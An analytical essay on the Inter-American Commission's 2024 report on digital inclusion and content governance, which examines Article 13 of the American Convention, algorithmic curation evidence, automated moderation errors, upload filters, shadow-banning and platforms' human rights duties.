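# The 2024 Inter-American report on digital inclusion and internet content governance

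## How the report was made and the law it rests on

*Digital Inclusion and Internet Content Governance* (2024) is a report of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR), the human rights monitor of the Organization of American States (OAS). The Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, then the Colombian lawyer Pedro Vaca Villarreal, wrote it. At the OAS's request, the report covers both who in the Americas can get online and use the internet well, and who decides which posts people see there. Platforms leave many of those decisions to software, and much of the report explains what a 1969 human rights treaty requires of governments, and through them of companies, when that happens.

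### The institutions and the weight of a report

The Commission has seven members and sits in Washington. It receives complaints against states, visits countries and publishes reports. It can also take a case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica. The Court interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It also gives advisory opinions on what the Convention means, without deciding a dispute.

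The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and Canada has done neither. For those two countries, the Commission relies on the older American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man of 1948. The treaty at the centre of the report therefore binds many of the countries where the large platforms have users, but not the United States, where most of those platforms have their headquarters.

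The Commission created the Office of the Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression (the Rapporteurship) in 1997, according to *Uruguay’s Edison Lanza has work cut out as new OAS special rapporteur* (2014), a profile of Vaca's predecessor by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). The office writes annual and country reports, visits member states and advises the Commission on complaints, according to the Due Process of Law Foundation (DPLF). It does not decide cases.

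The IACHR report describes its purpose as "clear normative guidance" for states and others. Like other thematic reports from this office, it is not a treaty or a judgment, and a state does not break international law merely by ignoring one of its recommendations. The authority of each statement in the report depends on its basis. Many paragraphs restate the Court's holdings, which a state that has joined the Convention has good reason to treat as law, but others go further than the judgments they cite.

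One footnote draws on the Court's judgment about the Pueblo Bello massacre in Colombia, where paramilitaries abducted and killed villagers. The Court held that a state has a duty to protect people from private parties only if it knows of a real and immediate risk to a particular person or group and has a reasonable possibility of preventing the harm. The Rapporteurship considers that states could likewise be responsible when companies damage freedom of expression online, if the state knew or could have known of the risk and took no reasonable measures. This extension may be sound, but a massacre is very different from the deletion of a post, and the footnote supports the extension with an article by a former rapporteur, Eduardo Bertoni, rather than with a judgment about a platform.

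### From the first internet reports to the vote

The Rapporteurship had already published two general reports on the internet. *Freedom of Expression and the Internet* (2013) urged states not to hold intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or index other people's content, responsible for that content. *Standards for a Free, Open and Inclusive Internet* (dated March 2017, but listed under 2016 in the OAS's *Thematic Reports*) called for internet policy to be based on respect for human rights. In 2024, the Rapporteurship wrote that the debate had since moved from liability for users' words to the platforms' own role in shaping public discussion.

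On 5 February 2021 the Commission warned that freedom of expression online had reached an "inflection point" in the hemisphere. It pointed to a deteriorating public debate, the need to reconcile content moderation with democratic and human rights standards, and a shortage of digital literacy. The three chapters of the 2024 report cover nearly the same topics. The Commission responded to its warning by opening the Dialogue of the Americas on Freedom of Expression on the Internet, a consultation with states, companies, academics and civil society. Its first phase included at least 25 public forums, 27 interviews with experts, 108 contributions in various formats and 38 survey replies. The states that replied to the surveys wrote about content moderation, which the Rapporteurship took as a sign of their interest in it.

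For the second phase the Rapporteurship formed an ad hoc committee of four members, who followed and supported the drafting:

- Observacom, an observatory of media regulation in Latin America
- R3D, a Mexican digital rights organization
- ALAI, the Latin American association of internet companies
- the government of Chile, through its mission to the OAS

The OAS General Assembly, where the member states sit, formally requested the report in Lima in October 2022, while the Dialogue was under way. It asked the Rapporteurship to cover digital access and inclusion, with particular attention to literacy, civic skills and content moderation, and took up the request again in Washington in June 2023. The member states themselves therefore asked for guidance on moderation, though this does not commit them to accepting it.

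Between the two sessions, Vaca took representatives of Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay to the San Francisco area. The IACHR's *SRFOE visited Internet companies and organizations to discuss human rights and technology* (2023) describes two days of meetings with Twitter, Meta, Google, TikTok, Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and Creative Commons. TikTok's staff presented part of the code behind its recommendation algorithms. The states' representatives discussed their worries about private moderation, as well as the unforeseen consequences of state and company measures against disinformation during elections.

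The acknowledgements in the IACHR report list fourteen states, but not Brazil, although it took part in the California trip. They also list several dozen organizations, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Unesco, and four that run or build internet services: Twitter, Meta, Mozilla and Wikimedia. The Rapporteurship especially thanks El Veinte, a Colombian group that defends freedom of expression in court, for its contributions to the drafting. Sweden, the Netherlands and the Ford Foundation paid for the work. The contributors did not necessarily agree with the result, and on several points they plainly wanted different things.

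The Commission approved the report on 4 June 2024 by an absolute majority, at least four of its seven members. Commissioner Edgar Stuardo Ralón Orellana attached a reasoned dissent. By March 2026 he was the Commission's president. Observacom's *Convocatoria para el cargo de Relator/a Especial para la Libertad de Expresión* (2026) contains a letter to him and his colleagues in which civil society organizations stressed the importance of choosing the next rapporteur.

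Vaca took up the post on 6 October 2020 for a three-year term, renewable once (IACHR, 2020). On 27 October 2026, Vanguardia's *La CIDH elige a Viviana Giacaman nueva Relatora* (2026) reported that the Commission had chosen the Chilean journalist Viviana Giacaman Sarah to succeed him, starting on 1 December 2026.

### Access and digital literacy

The IACHR report devotes a long chapter to people who are offline or poorly connected before it turns to content moderation. According to the International Telecommunication Union, 13 percent of people in the Americas had no internet access in 2023. The Rapporteurship says that access requires not only a connection but also a suitable device, an affordable price, content in people's own language and the skill to use it. It recommends public investment, support for community-run networks, and net neutrality, the rule that providers carry all traffic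 without discrimination. It accepts zero-rated plans, which let customers use a few chosen apps without paying for data, only as a temporary exception, because they give poorer users only part of the internet. It also says schools should teach digital literacy at every level, starting with how to operate the tools, then how to judge content critically and then how to create it, and should cover how artificial intelligence works and its risks. States had sent the Rapporteurship more and better material about cables and coverage than about teaching. Some of the chapter's evidence is old. Its figure that owning a mobile phone costs 40 percent of the population an average of 17 percent of their income comes from a 2016 publication by GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

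### What Article 13 allows a state to do

Article 13 of the Convention protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. This freedom has an individual side, the right to speak, and a collective side, the right of everyone else to hear. A state may hold people liable for what they have said, but it may not stop them from saying it, which would be prior censorship. The text makes one express exception to this ban, which allows the law to control access to public entertainments in advance to protect children and adolescents.

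The article also forbids indirect restrictions, such as the abuse of controls over newsprint or broadcasting frequencies, and it mentions private controls as well as government ones. The drafters in 1969 were thinking of newspapers and radio, but the mention of private controls now gives the Rapporteurship a basis in the text for discussing companies at all.

Liability imposed after publication must itself pass the three-part test. A ministry might ask a platform to take down a post alleging election fraud.

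1. **Legality.** A law must already provide for the restriction in clear terms. The ministry cannot rely on the platform's terms of service instead, since the Rapporteurship warns states against using company rules to widen the grounds that the law contains.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that the Convention recognizes: the rights or reputation of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Sparing the ministry embarrassment is not on the list.
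3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The state must show a direct and immediate connection between this particular post and the threat, and must have no less intrusive way of meeting it. A public rebuttal would often be enough.

The report's wording of the test varies slightly, and some paragraphs list proportionality as a fourth item, but the substance stays the same. The test applies to legislatures, ministries and judges. The Rapporteurship considers blocking whole websites or IP addresses to fight disinformation a form of censorship that can be justified only if it is necessary and proportionate. It tells courts to give reasons for their decisions and to avoid exorbitant fines, prison sentences and the closure of accounts. It also rejects any model in which a government agency without real independence acts as arbiter of moderation.

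All of this falls under the first of a state's two duties under the Convention, the duty to *respect* rights, which mainly requires the state not to interfere. The second, the duty to *ensure* rights, requires a state to pass the laws and take the measures that people need to exercise their freedom of expression, and to step in when it knows, or should know, that someone else is infringing it. For this duty, the report relies on a 2021 judgment against Honduras about Miskito divers who were killed or injured while working for fishing companies. The Court held that states must prevent, punish and redress human rights violations by private companies. The Rapporteurship applies that holding to companies that moderate speech. It adds that users must be able to go to an independent court, whatever complaints procedure the platform offers.

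The state's duties to respect and to ensure freedom of expression can conflict. If coordinated abuse drives a journalist off a platform, the duty to ensure her freedom of expression is a reason for the state to intervene. But if the state orders the platform to delete whatever looks abusive, it will probably remove lawful criticism too and breach its duty to respect the freedom of others. The Rapporteurship leaves it to judges to weigh the two duties in each case. It also accepts that it may be proper for a platform to remove content under its own rules but improper for a court to order the removal of similar content, because a court order is an act of the state.

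### Why European law does not transfer directly

The Rapporteurship thinks legislators in the Americas can learn from the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation that requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for fundamental rights. It also warns that European law is based on a different legal text.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits "formalities, conditions, restrictions" on expression and does not ban prior censorship. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British injunctions that had stopped the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from printing material from a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It held that restraint before publication is not forbidden as such but calls for the most careful scrutiny. A court applying Article 13 of the American Convention would be unlikely to get as far as that scrutiny, because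 the article generally prohibits prior censorship. In 2001 the Inter-American Court found that Chile had violated Article 13 by banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

The American Convention also protects speech more strongly in two other ways. It has a clause on indirect restrictions, which the European Convention lacks. On hate speech, Article 13 requires states to prohibit only incitement to lawless violence or similar action, whereas the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty in the field, also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility. States in the Americas may still restrict milder hateful speech, but each restriction must pass the three-part test.

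The Inter-American Court had compared the treaties as early as 1985, in an advisory opinion on laws that made journalists join a professional association. It concluded that the drafters of the American Convention had designed its guarantees to be "more generous", and that a narrower rule in another treaty does not justify reading the Convention narrowly. A country that copied a European Union law would therefore need to check each clause against Article 13. The Rapporteurship is less strict in its own footnotes on illegal content, where it cites European judgments to support the view that commercial portals must act against clearly unlawful comments by users. Citing a foreign court in support does not mean adopting its standard, but given the warning, a reader may wonder why those judgments apply so readily in the Americas.

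### Moderation and curation

The Rapporteurship acknowledges that neither "content moderation" nor "content curation" has a single definition. It takes its definitions from the Dialogue and from papers by civil society groups, including one that R3D, a member of the ad hoc committee, wrote with the Latin American network AlSur.

*Content moderation* is the organized practice of screening what users post and view on a platform. People or software can do it, before or after publication, on the platform's initiative or in response to a complaint. Users can also moderate among themselves. A platform may remove a post temporarily or permanently, hide it in one country only, act against the account, add a label or extra information, or cut off the post's advertising income.

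*Content curation* means automated decisions about the reach, ranking, promotion or visibility of content, usually based on a profile of each user. A curated post stays online, but it may reach millions of people or almost nobody.

Both definitions are deliberately broad, since a report that covered only deletion would miss most of what platforms do. The breadth is a drawback when dealing with prior censorship, because the report lists screening before publication as an ordinary type of moderation, alongside screening afterwards, and the footnotes mistakenly describe the two in the same way. Under Article 13, the difference between them is fundamental when a state does the screening or requires a company to do it.

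## What the report says about algorithms, automated moderation and generative AI

### From a user's habits to a "bubble"

The IACHR report lists curation among the causes of what it calls the deterioration of public debate, even though curation leaves posts online. It makes this argument across two chapters.

A platform collects data on a user's habits and uses software to build a profile, which may include guesses about protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The software then ranks posts by how likely they are to keep the user engaged, because the platform's business depends on holding attention. Posts that match the user's views rank high, and each click on one updates the profile. Eventually, in the Rapporteurship's words, the user "stops searching for information and becomes sought after by content". This creates a "bubble" in which people seldom see opposing views and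 their "extremist or sensationalist interests" deepen.

The Rapporteurship objects to platforms ranking posts for engagement and profit, but it doesn't want them to stop ranking altogether. It accepts that without curation and moderation, users' feeds would be full of spam and irrelevant or incomprehensible posts.

The report does not base these claims on the Rapporteurship's own measurements or on experiments with feeds. As evidence for the bubbles, it twice cites a 2019 memoir by Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. It also draws on a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and on contributions to the Dialogue of the Americas. Its claim that platforms profit from promoting harmful content relies on Amnesty International's 2022 findings about Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.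 The report's wording also becomes firmer as it goes on. In paragraph 26 it says that platforms "may" find polarization profitable, but in paragraphs 46 and 183 it presents the bubbles as an established fact.

### What experiments on feeds have found

To test whether social media feeds polarize people, researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US presidential election and compared them with other users. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, summarizes two of the experiments. In one, people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and in the other, they saw fewer reshared posts. Neither change made their opinions less polarized in surveys. If like-minded posts were pushing people to extremes, one would expect seeing fewer of them to help at least a little. But an election campaign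 may be a hard time to find such an effect, since many people have already taken sides.

An experiment on X found different effects of the feed from those the Rapporteurship describes. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), researchers randomly assigned active users to either the platform's curated feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the curated feed engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization (hostility towards the other political side).

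The two switches may have had different effects because people on the curated feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they returned to the chronological feed. A law that gave every user a chronological option might therefore do little to reverse the curated feed's earlier effects. The researchers also found an overall shift in one political direction and no increase in polarization, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a bubble pushes each user further towards their existing views.

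The 2026 paper also presents a model in which a chronological feed made the debate as a whole less segregated, even though the experiment had found no change in individual polarization. The chronological feed also reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, although engagement rose in about a third of the model's runs. Surveys of individuals could miss this kind of effect, but the model's result depends on its assumptions about how users behave.

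Comparing the two feeds on X does not isolate the effect of ranking either. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that the curated feed also contains posts from accounts the user does not follow. The algorithm therefore exposes users to people outside the circle they have chosen, although those people may agree with them.

Other work supports the Rapporteurship more directly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that combined personal profiles with a reward for engagement, the combination that worries the Rapporteurship. Together they increased audience polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. The paper also describes a field experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder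 people's feeds. Affective polarization rose when they moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up the feed, and fell when they moved those posts down. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another field experiment in which news delivered by an algorithm changed people's affective polarization.

Evidence also suggests that ranking favours some politicians over others. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) examined posts by 436 German politicians and found that X's default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Higher engagement with the party's posts explained part of the gap, and unknown factors linked to party affiliation also seemed to contribute. The study audited only what the feed displayed, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

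The studies support a narrower claim than the Rapporteurship's. Ranking changes what people see and can change what they think, and hostile posts near the top of a feed can make people more hostile. There is much weaker evidence that algorithms make people more extreme by showing them mostly views they already agree with. The studies are also only indirect evidence about Latin America, since the Facebook and Instagram experiments concerned a US election and the audit a German one. But even without filter bubbles, platforms should have to explain their ranking, because it changes users' opinions without their knowing why.

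### Why filters remove lawful posts and miss unlawful ones

The Rapporteurship accepts that large platforms need software to moderate at scale. It argues that automated systems remove speech that human rights law protects and leave up speech that it does not. Both mistakes happen because a system learns from examples of posts that moderators should remove, and then looks for similar ones. It may remove a woman's post that quotes an insult in order to report it, because the post resembles the original abuse, and it may miss a threat in local slang because the threat resembles none of the examples.

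The Rapporteurship attributes part of the problem to the people who build the systems. It quotes Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who traced the biases of platform rules and algorithms to the narrow social world of Silicon Valley. The Rapporteurship expects the errors to most affect groups that already face discrimination, and cites 2021 research by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues on the risks that automated hate speech moderation poses to LGBTQ users.

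Two of the Latin American examples in the footnotes concern Colombia. In the first, a 2022 decision, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered a cartoon of police violence. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and its software then removed copies automatically. The Board overturned the removal. The second is a 2021 article by R3D about posts on the Colombian protests that disappeared from Instagram. The company blamed a faulty update. In both cases, automation removed political speech of obvious public interest. The causes were a wrong database entry and, if Instagram was right, a bug, so neither case is a good example of software misreading context.

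People can also exploit automated moderation. The Rapporteurship describes groups that flood a platform with complaints about one user until the system acts against the account. Others file false copyright claims against journalism, and the Rapporteurship cites reports of this from Colombia and Ecuador. It also mentions officials who play music while on duty so that copyright filters will block videos of them. Its source for this is a 2022 CNN report in which a California lawmaker accused police of doing so with Disney songs. A more accurate filter would not help much in such cases, because the music is under copyright.

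Scale makes all of this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, the rules forbid only unlawful speech, and 1 percent of the posts break them. A filter classifies both lawful and unlawful posts correctly 95 percent of the time. It removes 9,500 of the 10,000 unlawful posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 lawful ones. About five in every six removals are therefore mistakes.

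The same invented platform would do better with a more accurate filter:

| Accuracy on each kind of post | Unlawful posts removed | Unlawful posts left up | Lawful posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 10 | 990 | 9% |

A platform can also set its software to remove only posts that are almost certainly unlawful. The software might then remove just 0.1 percent of lawful posts, or 990, but catch only 60 percent of the unlawful ones and leave 4,000 online. A platform can therefore face complaints about censorship and neglect at the same time. Average error rates also hide unequal treatment. The 95 percent filter might wrongly remove one in five lawful posts written in one community's dialect, compared with about one in twenty for the average user.

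### Whether newer models can read context

The Rapporteurship states without qualification that automated systems "lack the capacity to identify nuance" or context. As a general claim about machines, this is out of date. The sources cited for it date from 2018 to 2023, and most of the software they discuss was much cruder than today's. A large language model can read a post together with the surrounding conversation and a written policy, and can often tell an insult from a complaint about one.

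The right decision about a post may still depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as who the speaker is or what happened in a village that morning. The Rapporteurship also notes that most online content is in English, while about 40 million people in Latin America speak Indigenous languages. A model has far less text in Quechua or Guaraní to learn from, so good results in English, or even in Spanish, are weak evidence of how it would treat speakers of those languages. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the table shows that half of all removals on the invented platform would be mistakes.

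The Rapporteurship's recommendations are more durable than the claim they are based on, because a better model would make fewer mistakes but would not remove the reason for any of them. The Rapporteurship wants platforms to use artificial intelligence only where necessary and proportionate, and to avoid systems that produce discriminatory results. It also wants people who are competent to assess context to review content in complex categories such as hate speech, disinformation and the glorification of terrorism.

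### Upload filters and the Polish case

An upload filter checks a post before anyone else can see it and may block it. The Rapporteurship thinks this looks like prior censorship, which Article 13 generally forbids. It develops the point through a European case, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), in which Poland challenged part of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive.

Article 17 of the directive makes platforms liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. A platform can escape liability if, among other things, it makes its "best efforts" to block works that their owners have identified, removes other works quickly after a proper notice and tries to prevent them from returning. Poland argued that platforms could do this only by automatically filtering uploads in advance, and that such filtering undermined the essence of freedom of expression. The Court's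 advocate general, who advises it independently before it rules, agreed that the filters were in practice "prior restraints".

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the directive in effect required automated filters, but upheld it because the judges considered the restriction proportionate to the protection of copyright. They added that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful content, and that the law must contain clear rules and safeguards against abuse, especially when the process is automatic.

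The Rapporteurship sees merit in these limits but does not accept the conclusion. Article 13's general ban on prior censorship applies however accurate a filter is, so a filter that made no mistakes would still be prior censorship in the Americas, even though it could satisfy the European court. The 95 percent filter in the invented example would probably fail in both systems because it removes so much lawful speech.

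A footnote in the IACHR report gives a reason, taken from a 2019 report by the UN special rapporteur, to object even to a compulsory filter that stops only unlawful posts. Normally a state that wants to restrict speech must justify the restriction. A compulsory filter shifts that burden to the author, who must argue for publication after the post has been blocked without any procedure.

The 2024 report criticizes filters more cautiously than the Rapporteurship's earlier standards for a free and open internet did. Those standards said that filters run by governments or companies, and not controlled by the user, are prior censorship and cannot be justified. The 2024 report repeats that sentence but concludes only that upload filters are "at the very least, problematic".

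Child sexual abuse material is the clear exception, which the Rapporteurship bases on states' duty to protect children under the American Convention and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Even here, a filter may act only after someone has fully and clearly identified the illegal content, and it must not affect other content. Software that looks for copies of known images fits that condition much better than software that guesses whether a new image is illegal.

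The report is harder to follow on other unprotected speech. Paragraph 259 says that war propaganda, incitement to violence and incitement to genocide should be punished afterwards, not censored in advance. Yet paragraph 212 would allow the same kinds of speech to be restricted "preemptively" where there is a clear and present danger of significant harm. The report also doesn't fully address companies' voluntary filters. A spam filter can stop a post before publication and is outside the user's control, so it would seem to fail the earlier standard, although the Rapporteurship plainly wants platforms to keep spam out.

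### Shadow-banning

The Rapporteurship regards measures short of deletion, such as reducing a post's reach, as less harmful than removal, but still wants platforms to use them with caution. It relies on a 2005 judgment against Chile, in which the Inter-American Court held that expressing an idea and spreading it are indivisible. Freedom of expression therefore includes using any appropriate means to reach as many people as possible. On this reading, limiting a post's reach can affect its author's freedom of expression even if the post stays online.

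The report's main concern is measures that users don't know about. "Shadow-banning" first meant hiding a user's posts from others while letting the user believe the posts were still visible. Experts now use the word for a wider range of hidden measures, such as leaving an account or hashtag out of search results or ranking a post so low that it is never recommended.

According to the Rapporteurship, such practices isolate people. Users lose influence over public debate, cannot judge how far their posts have spread, and find it harder to join or build communities. The practices especially harm groups with a history of discrimination and people who earn a living from their posts. Nearly all of this passage relies on one source, a 2022 report by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization. The Rapporteurship does not estimate how common these practices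 are.

Such an estimate would be difficult to make. Every ranking puts some posts below others, and outsiders can't tell whether a post reached few people because the platform demoted it or because nobody found it interesting. The report's definition of shadow-banning does not say what reach a post should have had without intervention, so a user who suspects a shadow-ban has no baseline for comparison. The report asks platforms to notify users, which would settle the matter if the platform had made a specific decision about a post or an account. Notice would help less if the post had scored badly under a general formula.

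### Generative AI

The report uses the word "generative" only once, although the Commission approved it about eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Paragraph 32 lists "generative artificial intelligence" with other digital tools, including recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising. The Rapporteurship says that these tools have shaped what users experience and have made it easier for extremist, misleading and hateful speech to spread, but does not say what generative AI in particular contributes.

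Deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images or recordings, also appear once. Paragraph 35 quotes the UN special rapporteur's 2019 report on online hate speech, which lists them with bots, disinformation and mob attacks.

The report discusses artificial intelligence in general mostly in the chapter on access and literacy, where six paragraphs deal with what people should learn about it. Paragraph 143 calls for training for designers, public bodies and the general public, and paragraph 155 adds workplaces. Paragraph 166 asks states to promote understanding of AI tools and of the risks to human rights in their design and use. The chapter on content governance treats AI mainly as a tool that platforms use for moderation. None of the seventeen recommendations at the end mentions AI.

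The report gives more attention to virtual and augmented reality, with two paragraphs on how moderators might have to watch people's movements and expressions as well as their words, which would endanger privacy. That concern was reasonable in 2024, but generative AI has turned out to be more urgent.

Much of the report's legal reasoning still applies to material made with AI. If a user posts a deepfake of a candidate, a state that wants it removed must pass the three-part test, as it would for any other user's post. A ban on all AI-made political videos would probably fail that test, since it would also cover satire and harmless illustrations. Text written by a platform's own chatbot is a harder case because the report's rules on liability concern content from third parties.

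## What the report asks of platforms and states

### How a treaty between states reaches a company

The American Convention binds states, not companies, so the Rapporteurship bases its requests to platforms on United Nations standards for business and the Inter-American Court's judgment about the Miskito divers of Honduras.

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should respect human rights, and people harmed by companies should have a remedy. A company should adopt a human rights policy at its most senior level, carry out due diligence and repair the harm it causes. Due diligence means looking for actual and possible harm, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. The principles cover businesses of every size, but large ones and those that could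 do severe harm should do more. The principles create no new obligations in international law, so a platform that ignores them breaks the law only where national law requires the same conduct.

The divers' case creates duties, but only for states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on a case involving 42 victims from a poor and isolated part of Honduras. Thirty-four were divers who suffered accidents on deep dives, and twelve of them died. Another seven died after a butane tank exploded on their boat, and a child abandoned in a canoe by a boat owner is still missing. Divers worked with defective equipment and little or no training. Honduras issued safety regulations for the industry in 2001 but did not supervise the work properly.

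Honduras accepted responsibility in a settlement, and both sides asked the Court to explain what states must do about companies. The Court said states must adopt regulations requiring companies to take steps to respect human rights, "especially in relation to hazardous activities". These rules should make companies assess risks continuously, respond in proportion and repair any damage, but they need not make companies guarantee results.

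The Rapporteurship extends the judgment to social media companies but leaves out the words about hazardous activities. The extension is defensible, since the word "especially" does not limit the judgment to those activities and the Court said that corporate responsibility applies in every sector. But the Court set the standard without a public hearing, in a case where the parties had already agreed. A 2017 judgment against Peru, which the Rapporteurship mentions only briefly, is closer to the subject. It concerned a company that punished an employee for speaking, and the Court applied an adapted three-part test.

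It is also unclear how much states must do. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Miskito Divers* describes the judgment as affirming a general duty to pass mandatory due diligence laws. In paragraph 222 of the IACHR report, states are "obliged" to regulate companies, but then they "should encourage" platforms to comply, which "may mean" adopting measures. Paragraph 237 again refers to an obligation and extends it to legislation.

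Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* describes a more basic objection, that platforms cannot apply human rights treaties because the treaties place no obligations on companies. One reply is that everyone must respect human rights and that treaties add duties for states. The Rapporteurship doesn't have to settle this, because a state can turn its own treaty duty into a national law that binds the company. In a separate opinion in the divers' case at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, Judge Pazmiño asked whether states should remain the only primary bearers of international responsibility, now that companies operate globally. While states keep that role, the Rapporteurship's demands on platforms depend on national legislatures. Chile can regulate what Meta does to users in Chile, but the Convention cannot make the United States regulate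 the company.

### Whether a company's rules can count as law

The Rapporteurship wants platforms to apply the three-part test to their own rules. Legality is the hardest part to transfer, because the Court said in a 1986 advisory opinion that "laws" in the Convention are general rules that an elected legislature has passed and the executive has promulgated. The people who write Instagram's community standards are not elected. The Rapporteurship calls this a "conceptual challenge" and offers two answers.

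One answer is for the legislature to delegate rule-making, which the Court allows if the constitution permits it and effective controls apply. The Rapporteurship's examples include the European Union's Digital Services Act and Section 230, a United States law. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Section 230 instead protects a company from liability when it restricts, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable, so the company is free to act without the controls that the Court requires. The Rapporteurship also concedes that some countries in the region have not delegated any rule-making.

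The Rapporteurship also argues that platforms regulate their users whether or not a law gave them that power. The Court has said that states must ensure the private controls mentioned in Article 13 do not violate freedom of expression. The Rapporteurship concludes that platforms must meet "minimum parameters of legality". Their rules must be clear, specific and public, with concrete examples. A platform should say who helped write the rules, what it may do to a post and how a user can appeal. If it leaves up some posts that break the rules because the public has an interest in seeing them, it should explain how it decides. Colombia's Constitutional Court similarly held in 2023 that platforms must respect fundamental rights if their regulatory power can affect those rights.

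Clearer rules would help users. *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020) cites a ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech policy. The public rules protected groups such as women and Black people, but the internal rules made an exception, which users could not have learned from the public version, for "subsets" such as female drivers.

The legality requirement is easier for Benesch to apply to companies because she works with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets that treaty, accepts a norm as law if it is public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. A company's rules can meet that standard but not the Inter-American Court's definition, which also requires that an elected legislature pass the law.

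The Rapporteurship's answer therefore only partly succeeds. Under the principle of legality, people know in advance what they may not say, and they help set those limits through their representatives. Clear community standards provide only the advance notice. The Rapporteurship asks platforms to involve users and civil society in drafting, but companies can ignore their input. A statute limiting what company rules may forbid could close much of the gap. Without one, clear drafting is a good standard for platforms, but it doesn't amount to legality in the Convention's sense.

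### Legitimate aims and proportionate measures

A platform's rules should serve the same aims that Article 13 allows states to pursue. A company may add others, such as protecting copyright or gender equality, if it can show how they fit within those aims. The Rapporteurship lets companies cite national security, but Benesch would not. In her view, a company must obey a state's legitimate order, but it intrudes on the state's sovereignty if it restricts speech for national security on its own initiative. Her rule seems better, particularly since the Rapporteurship worries about informal government pressure on platforms.

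The list also fits routine moderation poorly. A chess forum may want to delete posts about politics, and every platform wants to delete spam. Neither kind of deletion clearly protects public order, health or morals. A broad reading of the "rights of others" could cover both, but Benesch warns that it would also cover almost any other moderation decision.

The Rapporteurship asks companies to apply the principles of necessity and proportionality by choosing the measure that restricts speech least. They should block posts and suspend or close accounts only as a last resort. They should also consider the political, cultural and linguistic context, and whether a restriction disproportionately affects groups long excluded from public debate.

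The Rapporteurship also says anyone restricting speech must demonstrate the threat "in specific and individualized fashion". The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that standard for states, and a ministry that wants one post removed can meet it. According to Benesch, Facebook alone was restricting more than a million items a day in 2020, not counting spam. Spending five minutes on each would take over 10,000 people working eight-hour days. A platform could more realistically justify each rule and penalty in advance, and explain an individual decision in detail when the user challenges it. The Rapporteurship does not make this distinction.

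Benesch, following the legal scholar Evelyn Mary Aswad, adds that a company should test whether its measures work. A company that bans users, for example, should find out whether harmful speech declines or just moves to smaller platforms. The IACHR report recommends monitoring with indicators but does not specify what to measure.

### Notice, appeal and human review

The report's most practical demands are in paragraph 287, under which platforms should obtain users' free, prior and informed consent to their moderation rules and any later changes. In practice, such consent protects users very little. Benesch describes a laboratory study in which all 543 students joined an invented social network and said they had read its rules, which required them to give up their first-born children.

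The report says platforms should promptly tell users about any moderation measure, including lesser ones such as demonetization. They should give a clear and complete decision based on their rules, state whether they used automation, and explain how to appeal and on what terms.

Appeals must be easy to use and have a short, specific time limit. A platform must offer human review when the content or its political or cultural setting needs closer analysis, or when the penalty is severe. The Rapporteurship does not require a person to review every automated decision, but it wants qualified staff to look for systematic faults in automated moderation, for example by checking representative samples. Many users will not appeal, and sampling can reveal mistakes in their cases.

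Suppose a woman in Guatemala films police beating demonstrators and posts the video with a caption in K'iche', a Mayan language. The platform's software wrongly flags it as celebrating violence. Under the report's standards, the platform should first consider a warning screen. If it removes the video, it should tell her which rule it applied, that software was involved and how to appeal. If she appeals, she is entitled to human review because of the political context. According to a footnote, large platforms should take account of local languages and cultures, so the reviewer should be able to understand the caption.

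The reviewer sees that the video documents police violence and restores it. If the protest is already over, restoring the video may not be enough, and the platform may owe the woman who posted it an apology, a guarantee that it will not repeat the mistake, or compensation. If the reviewer instead rejects her appeal, she can still go to court. The platform should afterwards report on its moderation during the protests and on any contact with the authorities. If the police asked it to remove the video, it should disclose the request and the reasons they gave.

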